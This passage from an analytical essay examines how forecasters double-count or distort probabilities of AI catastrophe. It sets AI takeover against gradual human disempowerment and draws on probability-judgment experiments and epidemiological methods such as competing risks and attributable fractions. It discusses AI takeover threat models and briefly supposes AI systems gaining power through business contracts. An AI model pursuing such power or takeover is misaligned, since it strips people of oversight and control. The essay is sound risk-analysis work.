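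Adding the routes together again raises the question of whether they overlap. Routes defined by who ends up ruling would exclude each other, because two different groups can't both have final control of the future, but routes defined by how the rulers gained power might overlap. For instance, a president could team up with an AI company, only for an autocracy to steal the technology and overtake both. That future contains the beginning of one major route and the end of the other. The alliance also involves both a head of government and, most likely, a company leader, so subtracting the 8% for company leaders from the 23% can't be assumed to give the risk from governments without checking where the alliance was counted.

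### The price of putting a sequence in one branch

A scenario with several stages fits a tree with non-overlapping branches only if a stated rule assigns it to one branch. Different rules can be equally coherent and still lead to very different probabilities for the gradual pathway.

Suppose someone gives 8% to takeover without much erosion beforehand and 4% to permanent disempowerment without takeover. They also give 5% to erosion that people could still have reversed when the takeover came, and 3% to erosion that was already irreversible by then. Their total is 20%, and they could report it in at least three ways:

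| Rule for mixed futures | Gradual | Takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the last major event | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| Go by the first irreversible loss | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| Go by whatever began first | 12% | 8% | 20% |

The 2020 survey's exclusion clause works like the first row. Adding that row's 16% for takeover to the last row's 12% for gradual failure would give 28%, which counts the 8% of mixed futures twice.

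None of the rows shows how much risk a person could remove by preventing erosion, because each mixed future is placed in a single branch. Preventing it could remove as much as 12 points if all of those takeovers depended on the erosion, or closer to 4 if they would have succeeded anyway.

An extra fork would preserve it. After the fork for whether a takeover happens, the estimator could ask whether people had already lost much of their influence, and whether they could still have regained it. The tree would still show the four original probabilities, and nobody would have to classify a mixed future as gradual or sudden. But the estimator would have to guess more numbers, and the commenter who wanted a question about take-off speed in Herrington's tree conceded that too many questions would make the tree unwieldy.

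## Experiments on how listing causes changes their estimated probability

Experimental evidence supports Dung's point that people give too little weight to unnamed possibilities. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a car can fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches.

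Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with only three of the six named branches and were told that these probably didn't cover every possibility. If they had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have given "all other problems" the whole share that those causes had in the full tree. Slovic and colleagues also gave the first of the shortened trees to professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

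| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if nothing were lost | Actual "other" | Missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students assigned the rest of the missing probability to the causes still listed. They attributed 26% of failures to the battery when they saw the full tree, and 43% when they saw the first shortened one.

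Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Their table suggests the mechanics did a little better, moving 41% of the missing share compared with 16% for students with the same tree, though only 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

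In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. An incomplete list can therefore lower a person's estimate of the total probability as well as distort how they divide it among causes. But the experiment didn't check the estimates against repair records, so it doesn't show that people who saw the full tree were right.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three possible reasons for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), file them under a named branch whose boundaries are unclear (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Similarly, someone reading a published list of AI scenarios that omits gradual disempowerment might never think of it, might count it under a vague heading such as "misaligned AI", or might assume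 that experts would have listed it if it mattered.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

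P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can increase its support. For example, if H consists of H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂)

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause. The average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. People who judged "natural causes" as a single item gave 58%.

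The three causes don't overlap, so this is not double counting. A person can partition an event perfectly and still give its parts a higher total probability than the whole.

The larger estimate can be the more accurate one. In the mortality figures that Slovic and colleagues use, disease accounts for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, suicide and homicide combined, so 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. Unpacking would have increased the error for a category that people already overestimate, such as accidents.

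Support theory also implies that unpacking the alternative to a hypothesis lowers the hypothesis's estimated probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone's support is 2 for "AI catastrophe" and 8 for "no catastrophe", so they give catastrophe 20%. If a description that mentions gradual disempowerment raises the support for catastrophe to 3, the estimate becomes 3/11, or 27%. If the person then reads a list of ways humanity might survive, and support for "no catastrophe" rises from 8 to 12, the estimate returns to 20%. Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories could lower a reader's estimate in this way, and a list of disasters could raise it, even if neither contains new evidence.

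Checking that the two answers add up to 100% wouldn't reveal the problem. Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people give an event and its opposite normally add up to 100%, and under the formula they always do, whatever the values of s.

In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe an experiment in which one group judged the chance that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" and gave a higher median answer. There are two explanations for why unpacking an event in this way adds support. The longer description may have reminded some people of hung juries, a real possibility they had forgotten. It could also have made hung juries more prominent for people who had already considered them.

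### Drift towards equal shares

The number of items on a list can also affect their estimated probabilities, whatever the items are. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people's estimates are biased towards giving every possibility they consider the same probability. Psychologists call this equal share an ignorance prior, because someone with no relevant knowledge might start from it.

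Different wordings of the same event can suggest different numbers of possibilities. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two answers, yes and no, and a starting probability of 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven days and a starting probability of 1/7. Fox and Robert Clemen extended this work to the lists of events that decision analysts give people to assess, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005).

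If a list has two cells, "AI takeover" and "no catastrophe", each has a starting share of 1/2. Adding a third cell, "gradual disempowerment", reduces each starting share to 1/3. This lowers takeover's starting share but raises the total for catastrophe from 1/2 to 2/3.

People usually know something about the subject, so they move away from the equal shares, though perhaps not far enough. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. Each person saw either questions that suggested a yes-or-no answer or questions about the same events that suggested a comparison with a whole class of possibilities. The average answers were:

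| Event | Yes-or-no wording (equal share 50%) | Class wording | Equal share in the class wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| IBM's stock rises most of 30 | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| A described applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 60% | 48% | 10% |

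All five differences were in the predicted direction, including the one for weekdays, where the class wording was predicted to raise the estimate. The differences for the hottest day, the weekday and the job applicant were clear. The lacrosse difference passed one of the two main statistical tests, and the stock difference passed neither.

In another study, people chose between $10 for sure and $50 if IBM's stock rose the most. In Fox and Rottenstreich's original version, 23% took the gamble with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the class wording. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. But their participants couldn't win any money, whereas some of the original ones could.

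Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than the original. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The disagreement is largely about how to label the result. Three of the four studies replicated the effect, one of them for only two of its three questions.

One simple model treats each answer as a weighted average of the equal share and what the person's evidence supports. The differences in the table would then imply a weight on the equal share of anywhere from 4% to 47%, depending on the question. Suppose the weight is 20%, and someone's evidence supports 15% for takeover, 5% for gradual disempowerment and 80% for no catastrophe:

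- With two cells, catastrophe and no catastrophe, they report a total risk of (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 26%.
- With three cells, they report 18.7% for takeover and 10.7% for gradual disempowerment, a total of 29.3%.

The total rises by more than three points without any new evidence, and the estimate for gradual disempowerment is more than twice what the evidence supports. The size of the increase depends on the list. Adding a fifth line to the four-way ledger used for the 2025 dispute would raise the combined equal share of the catastrophes only from 75% to 80%, which adds one point to the total at the same weight.

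This drift could have produced the near-equal medians for the named scenarios in the 2020 expert survey, but so could real disagreement about which scenario is most likely.

Asking for ranges instead of single numbers doesn't necessarily prevent the list of possibilities from affecting people's estimates. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper estimates also depended on how many possibilities they were considering. In principle, an unsure person could still give a range wide enough to cover the estimates they would reach with different lists.

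### When naming an example lowers the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it is that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Some students judged this general description, while others judged whether she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". All three descriptions cover the same possibilities, but a child is much more likely to hate tarantulas than horses.

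Across the examples, the average estimate was 56% when the description was general, 57% when it named a representative case such as tarantulas, and 45% when it named an unrepresentative case such as horses. If people added the support for each example they thought of, mentioning horses could not have lowered the estimate.

The students' answers changed only when the unrepresentative example was part of the question. When other students first memorised a list of words that included the example, their average estimate for the general description was 55%, about the same as without the list. So having an example fresh in memory wasn't enough to change the estimate.

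Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples had no effect on the estimate, while listing atypical ones lowered it. For example, people think death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" is less likely than death from "a disease". The proposed explanation is that people picture a category narrowly. "Disease" makes them think of common fatal diseases, and naming cirrhosis replaces some of those instead of adding to them. An atypical example could still raise the estimate if it seemed more likely than the ones it replaced.

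In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that people also gave higher probabilities when the named examples were diverse than when they were similar. For example, an Italian businessman seems more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". A list that includes both a coup and a slow loss of influence may therefore produce a higher total than a list of three kinds of coup.

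Detail can also make an event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event often lowered estimates of its probability, especially when people already had the details in mind. Redden and Frederick attribute this to the longer description, which makes the event feel less simple, and people take that as a sign that it is less likely.

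Some people judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that this error was very common and that people seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who gives takeover 20% and gradual disempowerment 10% might put the chance of at least one of them at about 15%, although it can't be less than 20%. Double counting makes the total too high, but a person who corrects for overlap without writing down the numbers may end up with a total that is too low.

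Still, unpacking has continued to raise estimates in new settings. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that it significantly raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel. Together, the experiments suggest that unpacking often raises estimates, but that the effect depends on which examples are listed and whether people had already thought of them.

### Inflation or overdue correction

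The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public, who answered questions about cars, trials, pets and the weather, not AI catastrophe. Most had little reason to think about any one question for long. AI researchers may be more careful about their own subject, though they have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. The direction of the effects is therefore a better guide to AI forecasts than their size.

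Someone who lists gradual disempowerment as a separate cause will probably report a higher total probability. The total could rise because they had neglected the pathway and listing it corrected the mistake. It could also rise if they had already counted the pathway under takeover, because listing it separately makes it more prominent and adds another category that gets an equal share of the probability. Based on the experiments, we would expect a rise in both cases, so a rise alone doesn't show whether they corrected an omission or counted the pathway twice.

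There is some reason to suspect that people used to neglect gradual failure. Slovic and colleagues list several ways in which experts overlook paths to disaster, including slowness to notice chronic, cumulative effects. For instance, people had long recognised accidents to coal miners as a harm of burning coal, but were slow to discover the damage from acid rain. The public makes a similar mistake about causes of death, tending to overestimate dramatic ones and underestimate quiet ones that kill one person at a time. People in one set of studies thought homicide killed more Americans than diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many. Gradual disempowerment is undramatic by definition, so people who knew only stories of robot coups may well have given it too little probability.

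Listing causes may also inflate their estimated probability. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence indicates, by making it easier to imagine. They describe an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in salt by listing every way it could escape and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking that they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. Similarly, reading a sceptic's detailed case against gradual disempowerment could make someone more worried about it.

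Which explanation is more plausible depends on what the person believed beforehand. If a reader had never heard of the gradual pathway, some of the rise in their total may be a correction, as with the person who forgot about hung juries. A researcher who has counted slow handovers as takeovers for years needs no reminder, so if their total rises when the handovers get a separate line, the more likely cause is emphasis or the extra line. Redden and Frederick's results suggest that the researcher's total might even fall, because the details were already familiar.

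A simple experiment could separate some of these effects by randomly assigning forecasters to one of three lists. The first would have a single line for takeover, the second would split takeover into takeover by one AI system and takeover by several, and the third would have one line each for takeover and gradual disempowerment. All three would also include "other catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". If the second and third lists raised the total equally, the number of lines would probably explain most of the increase. If only the third raised it, the forecasters would be responding to gradual disempowerment itself. They could still be giving it too much weight, because the experiment would measure how the list changes their estimates, not how likely the catastrophe is.

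## How mortality statistics count deaths with several causes

A list of AI catastrophes can't be tested against a record of past ones. Mortality statisticians have many deaths to count, and they face the same overlap because many people die with several conditions. A man with diabetes may have a fatal heart attack, or a woman weakened by cancer may die of pneumonia. If statisticians counted such deaths once under each disease, the totals would add up to more than the number of people who died.

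### One underlying cause for each death

In 1948 an international conference agreed that the main mortality tables would count each death under a single underlying cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines this cause in *Cause of death* as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

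Doctors write the chain of causes in the first part of the death certificate, with the last event at the top. *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*, a WHO technical note, gives the example of a patient who had acute respiratory distress for two days, caused by ten days of pneumonia, which was caused by COVID-19. The death counts once, under COVID-19, although the respiratory distress came last.

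The second part of the certificate is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not links in that chain. According to instructions from the CDC, the US public health agency, if two sequences led to death or two conditions seem to have added together, the doctor uses the first part for the one they think most directly caused the death and the second part for the other.

Statisticians can measure the overlap between causes by counting every condition that a death certificate mentions. Campbell reports in *Geeking Out* that before the pandemic, 63% of US death certificates mentioned cancer or heart disease, and about 5% mentioned both. The separate shares for the two diseases therefore add up to about 68%.

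Under the 1948 rule, a takeover that grew out of erosion would count as erosion, because erosion started the chain. The 2020 expert survey used the opposite rule and counted it as a takeover. Either rule gives totals that add up, but mortality statisticians also record contributing causes. A forecaster could do the same by estimating how often erosion would be either the underlying cause of a failure or a contributing one.

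Anyone classifying an AI catastrophe also faces the doctor's problem of choosing between causes. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", a cyberattack brings down a society that years of smaller harms have weakened. If those harms made the attack more damaging but did not lead to it, a doctor following the CDC's instructions would probably put the attack in the first part and the harms in the second. The collapse would then count as sudden, though Kasirzadeh uses it to illustrate accumulative risk.

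### Erosion as an illness

Death certificates record deaths that have already happened. To estimate the chance of death, statisticians often use a model in which people move between states. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes a simple version called the illness-death model. Everyone starts in an initial state, some become ill, and some die, with or without having been ill. Illness is a transient state, which people can leave, and death is an absorbing state, which they cannot.

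Erosion can take the place of illness in this model. The initial state is a world in which people have kept their influence, and the absorbing states are takeover and permanent disempowerment without takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that erosion has a 0.40 chance of happening over the next 30 years. If it happens, takeover follows with probability 0.30 and permanent disempowerment without takeover with probability 0.25. If it doesn't, takeover has a probability of 0.10. Every takeover in the model is an existential catastrophe.

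| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion, then takeover | 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Erosion, then permanent disempowerment without takeover | 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Erosion, but no catastrophe | 0.40 × 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Takeover without erosion | 0.60 × 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Neither erosion nor catastrophe | 0.60 × 0.90 | 0.54 |

The probability of catastrophe is 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.28. The probability of takeover is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, and the probability of a catastrophe that involves erosion is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 0.40 because it counts the 0.12 for erosion followed by takeover twice.

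A person who mistook erosion itself for a catastrophe would do worse, adding its 0.40 to the 0.18 for takeover to get 0.58, more than twice the true total. That sum counts the 0.12 twice and also includes a separate 0.18 for futures in which people lose influence only temporarily or partially and no catastrophe follows.

### Competing risks

Once a world has eroded, takeover and quiet disempowerment are competing risks in the statistical sense, because whichever happens first prevents the other from happening as a separate catastrophe. Causes of death are also competing risks, since a person who dies of a stroke at 60 cannot die of cancer at 70. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* distinguishes two ways to measure such risks.

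The **cause-specific hazard** is the rate at which people die from a particular cause at a given moment, among those still alive. *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains that a patient who dies from any cause is no longer counted among those at risk. The **cumulative incidence** is the share of the original group that has died from a particular cause by a given time. It depends on the hazards of all the causes, because deaths from other causes reduce the number of people still at risk.

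For constant hazards a and b, the cumulative incidence of the first cause after t years is

a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

In the invented model, yearly hazards of 1.45% for takeover and 1.21% for permanent disempowerment would produce the 30% and 25% probabilities over 30 years. Out of 1,000 eroded worlds, about 14 would end in takeover in the first year and about 7 in the thirtieth. The yearly hazard would stay the same, but fewer than half of the worlds would still be at risk by then.

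Now suppose a forecaster estimates each danger separately, imagining a world without the other. The same hazards then give 35% for takeover and 30% for disempowerment. Added before rounding, these come to 66%, but the true chance of catastrophe in an eroded world is 55%. The sum is wrong because it combines probabilities from two different imaginary worlds. This mistake is harder to spot than the earlier ones because the two outcomes really are mutually exclusive.

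Medical researchers can make the same mistake with the standard Kaplan–Meier method if they treat patients who died of other causes as though they had left the study. *Analyses of cancer incidence and other morbidities in gamma irradiated B6CF1 mice* warns that this overstates cumulative incidence when there are competing risks.

Researchers in the 2020 survey may have lowered their estimates for superintelligence for a related reason, since possible earlier catastrophes reduce its cumulative incidence without changing its hazard.

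### Credit for prevention

Cumulative incidence gives the probability of each ending, but not how much of the risk a person could remove by preventing something. Estimating that requires a comparison with a hypothetical world in which that thing is prevented.

If nobody's influence eroded, every world in the model would have the 0.10 chance of takeover that uneroded worlds have now. The total would fall from 0.28 to 0.10, a cut of 0.18. This is less than the 0.22 that passes through erosion, because a tenth of the eroded worlds, or 0.04 of all futures, would still end in takeover. If takeover were prevented instead and no other failure replaced it, only the 0.10 for quiet disempowerment would remain, which is also a cut of 0.18.

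The two cuts add up to 0.36, which is more than all the risk there is. The reason is easier to see if the catastrophes are sorted by what would have stopped them:

| Catastrophe | Probability | Would preventing erosion stop it? | Would preventing takeover stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disempowerment without takeover | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Takeover that needed erosion | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
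| Takeover that did not need erosion | 0.10 | No | Yes |

Either kind of prevention would stop the 0.08 in the middle row, so it appears in both cuts.

The cut of 0.18 rests on the generous assumption that nothing replaces a prevented takeover. Of that 0.18, 0.12 comes from futures in which people have already lost much of their influence and are still in danger. If half of those futures end in permanent disempowerment anyway, the cut shrinks to 0.12. Under the constant hazards from the last example, about 18% of them would end that way before the 30 years were up, so the cut would be about 0.16.

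### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists usually express such cuts as a share of the total, called the attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes it as

(P(D) − P(D given no exposure)) / P(D)

where D is the disease. For erosion in the invented model, this is (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.28, or 64%. Takeover's share is also 64% if nothing replaces it, and the two sum to 129%.

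Epidemiologists routinely attribute a single case to several causes. The usual explanation comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who proposed in 1976 that a disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete. If any component is missing, that case does not occur. *The causal pie model* retells Rothman's example of a light at home, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is 100% responsible for the light, so their shares add up to "500% causality".

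*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years, compared with 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. Not smoking would therefore have prevented 9 of the 12 cases (75%), and not drinking would have prevented 8 (67%). These shares overlap because some of the cases needed both smoking and drinking.

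Shares can also add up to more than 100% because one factor works through another. Physical inactivity causes some heart disease by raising blood pressure, and *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that such a case counts towards every factor in the chain. Similarly, a failure in which erosion leads to takeover would count towards both.

Overlooking this can produce a bad argument against a neglected cause. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to workplace exposures. Critics replied that the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40%. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. The 40% estimate may have been too high, but subtracting the other shares couldn't show that.

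The same subtraction is valid for AI risk only when the shares form a partition, as they do in the 2020 survey. In the invented model, takeover accounts for 64% of the risk, but gradual causes are not limited to the remaining 36%, because erosion also accounts for 64%.

How much a cause matters also depends on how common the other causes are. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl whose legs turn yellow if the birds have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the condition is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will think it is dietary. Similarly, if erosion had a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.40, preventing takeover would cut the total by 0.26 instead of 0.18, even with no change in the AI systems' capabilities or goals. Two researchers who disagree about whether takeover or erosion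 is "the real problem" may likewise be judging the causes under different conditions.

The shares can be made to add up. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by giving a weight to each combination of causes instead of each cause. The three rows of the prevention table similarly make up 36%, 29% and 36% of the total, which sum to 100% apart from rounding. The drawback is that erosion no longer has a single number.

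That table also assumes that erosion never prevents a takeover, which the probabilities alone cannot establish. Erosion might prevent some takeovers, because AI systems that are gaining power through ordinary business contracts have less reason to seize it. If so, the takeovers that erosion causes must have a total probability above 0.08 to produce the same totals. Pearce and Greenland (2022) illustrate the general point with two imaginary people. One falls ill from either of two exposures, and the other only from both together. Each exposure alone makes one person ill and the two together make both ill, so the group's figures are the same as if the exposures acted separately.

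Levine's more practical objection is that attributable fractions describe the removal of a risk without specifying what would remove it. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would reduce obesity, and so would widespread liposuction, but the two would have quite different effects on deaths from obesity. Similarly, a law requiring a human signature on every government decision would make officials look more involved, but if they signed whatever the AI recommended, takeover would be as likely as before. The 0.18 is the gain from an intervention that no one has, one that would give eroded worlds the same risk as uneroded ones and change nothing else.

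### Ord on risk factors and combined risks

Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he describes risk factors as a different way of dividing up the same total risk. Someone can divide it among asteroids, pandemics, AI and so on, or ask how much of it would disappear without some background condition.

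Ord's main example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that a tenth of it would disappear if everyone knew that no such war would happen. War would then account for about one chance in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes Ord's conclusion that war contributes more than most of the specific risks in the book. Those 1.7 points are already counted in his estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and other risks that war would make worse.

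Ord adds that the contributions of risk factors don't have to sum to the total risk, because eliminating one changes how much eliminating another would reduce it. In the invented model, preventing erosion cuts the risk by 0.18, and then preventing takeover cuts it by only another 0.10. Reversing the order gives the same two numbers, if nothing replaces the takeovers.

Ord is wary of arguments that rely on two disasters striking together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so the combination can't contribute much unless the disasters are correlated. In the model, neither erosion nor takeover is rare, and erosion triples the chance of takeover, so they occur together with probability 0.12 instead of the 0.07 that independence would give. A reader who gives erosion only a 1% chance should share Ord's doubts, because erosion followed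 by takeover would then have a probability of just 0.3%.

An appendix to *The Precipice* deals with the surprising effects of combining risks. Some invented figures show why they are surprising. Suppose humanity faces one risk of 20% and another of 80%:

| How the two risks are related | Total risk | Cut from removing the 20% risk | Cut from removing the 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 100% | 20 points | 80 points |
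| They are independent | 84% | 4 points | 64 points |
| The smaller occurs only with the larger | 80% | None | 60 points |

If the risks are independent, the larger one is four times as big but sixteen times as important to remove, because most people saved from the smaller risk would die of the larger one. At 2% and 8%, removing the larger risk is only a little over four times as important. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. According to the reading notes, someone who can't estimate the correlation can calculate the total risk assuming independence, full correlation and full anti-correlation, and compare the results.

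In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) consider two independent catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and one that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Humanity has to survive both, so raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%. The first gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, and the second gives 3.2%. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. On average they spread the money too evenly and didn't respond enough to low chances of survival. Elga and colleagues link the even spread to earlier work, including Fox and Rottenstreich's study of equal shares.

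Their formula for the best allocation doesn't apply directly to erosion and takeover because the two are not independent. Spending that prevents erosion also makes takeover less likely, so treating them as separate risks would undervalue that spending.

### No death counts and no diagnosis

All of these methods were designed for data that AI forecasters don't have. A hazard for heart disease is estimated from a very large number of deaths, while the 1.45% yearly hazard of takeover was calculated from an invented 30%. Ord could put an upper limit on natural risks such as asteroids because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests a risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century. No comparable record exists for advanced AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that even his figures are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.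 Forecasters can therefore use these methods to check whether their credences fit together, but not whether they are reasonable.

The other difficulty is that erosion has no diagnostic criteria. Rothman and Greenland think even "smoking" is too vague to describe a cause, since it leaves out what people smoke, how often and for how long. "Humans losing influence" is much vaguer. Anyone who models it as a state has to choose a threshold, and the choice affects the results. Levine points out that broadening the definition of an exposure increases its attributable fraction, provided the newly included people are at higher risk than those still left out.

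Suppose the original 0.40 covered worlds in which AI makes most important decisions in government and business. A looser threshold, such as AI doing most office work, might cover 0.80. If the newly included worlds have a 12% chance of takeover and the remaining 0.20 have a 6% chance, nothing about the futures themselves has changed:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of erosion | 0.40 | 0.80 |
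| Chance of catastrophe in an eroded world | 55% | 34% |
| Catastrophe that passes through erosion | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Share attributable to erosion | 64% | 79% |
| Total probability of catastrophe | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Two forecasters with identical expectations could therefore report that erosion accounts for 64% or 79% of the risk. If a reader multiplies one forecaster's probability of erosion by the other's probability of catastrophe given erosion, the resulting probability of catastrophe through erosion could be as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.44, though both forecasters would put it at about 0.25.

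A threshold can also be too strict. If "erosion" means that people have lost their influence and can never regain it, then erosion is an absorbing state and already counts as the catastrophe.
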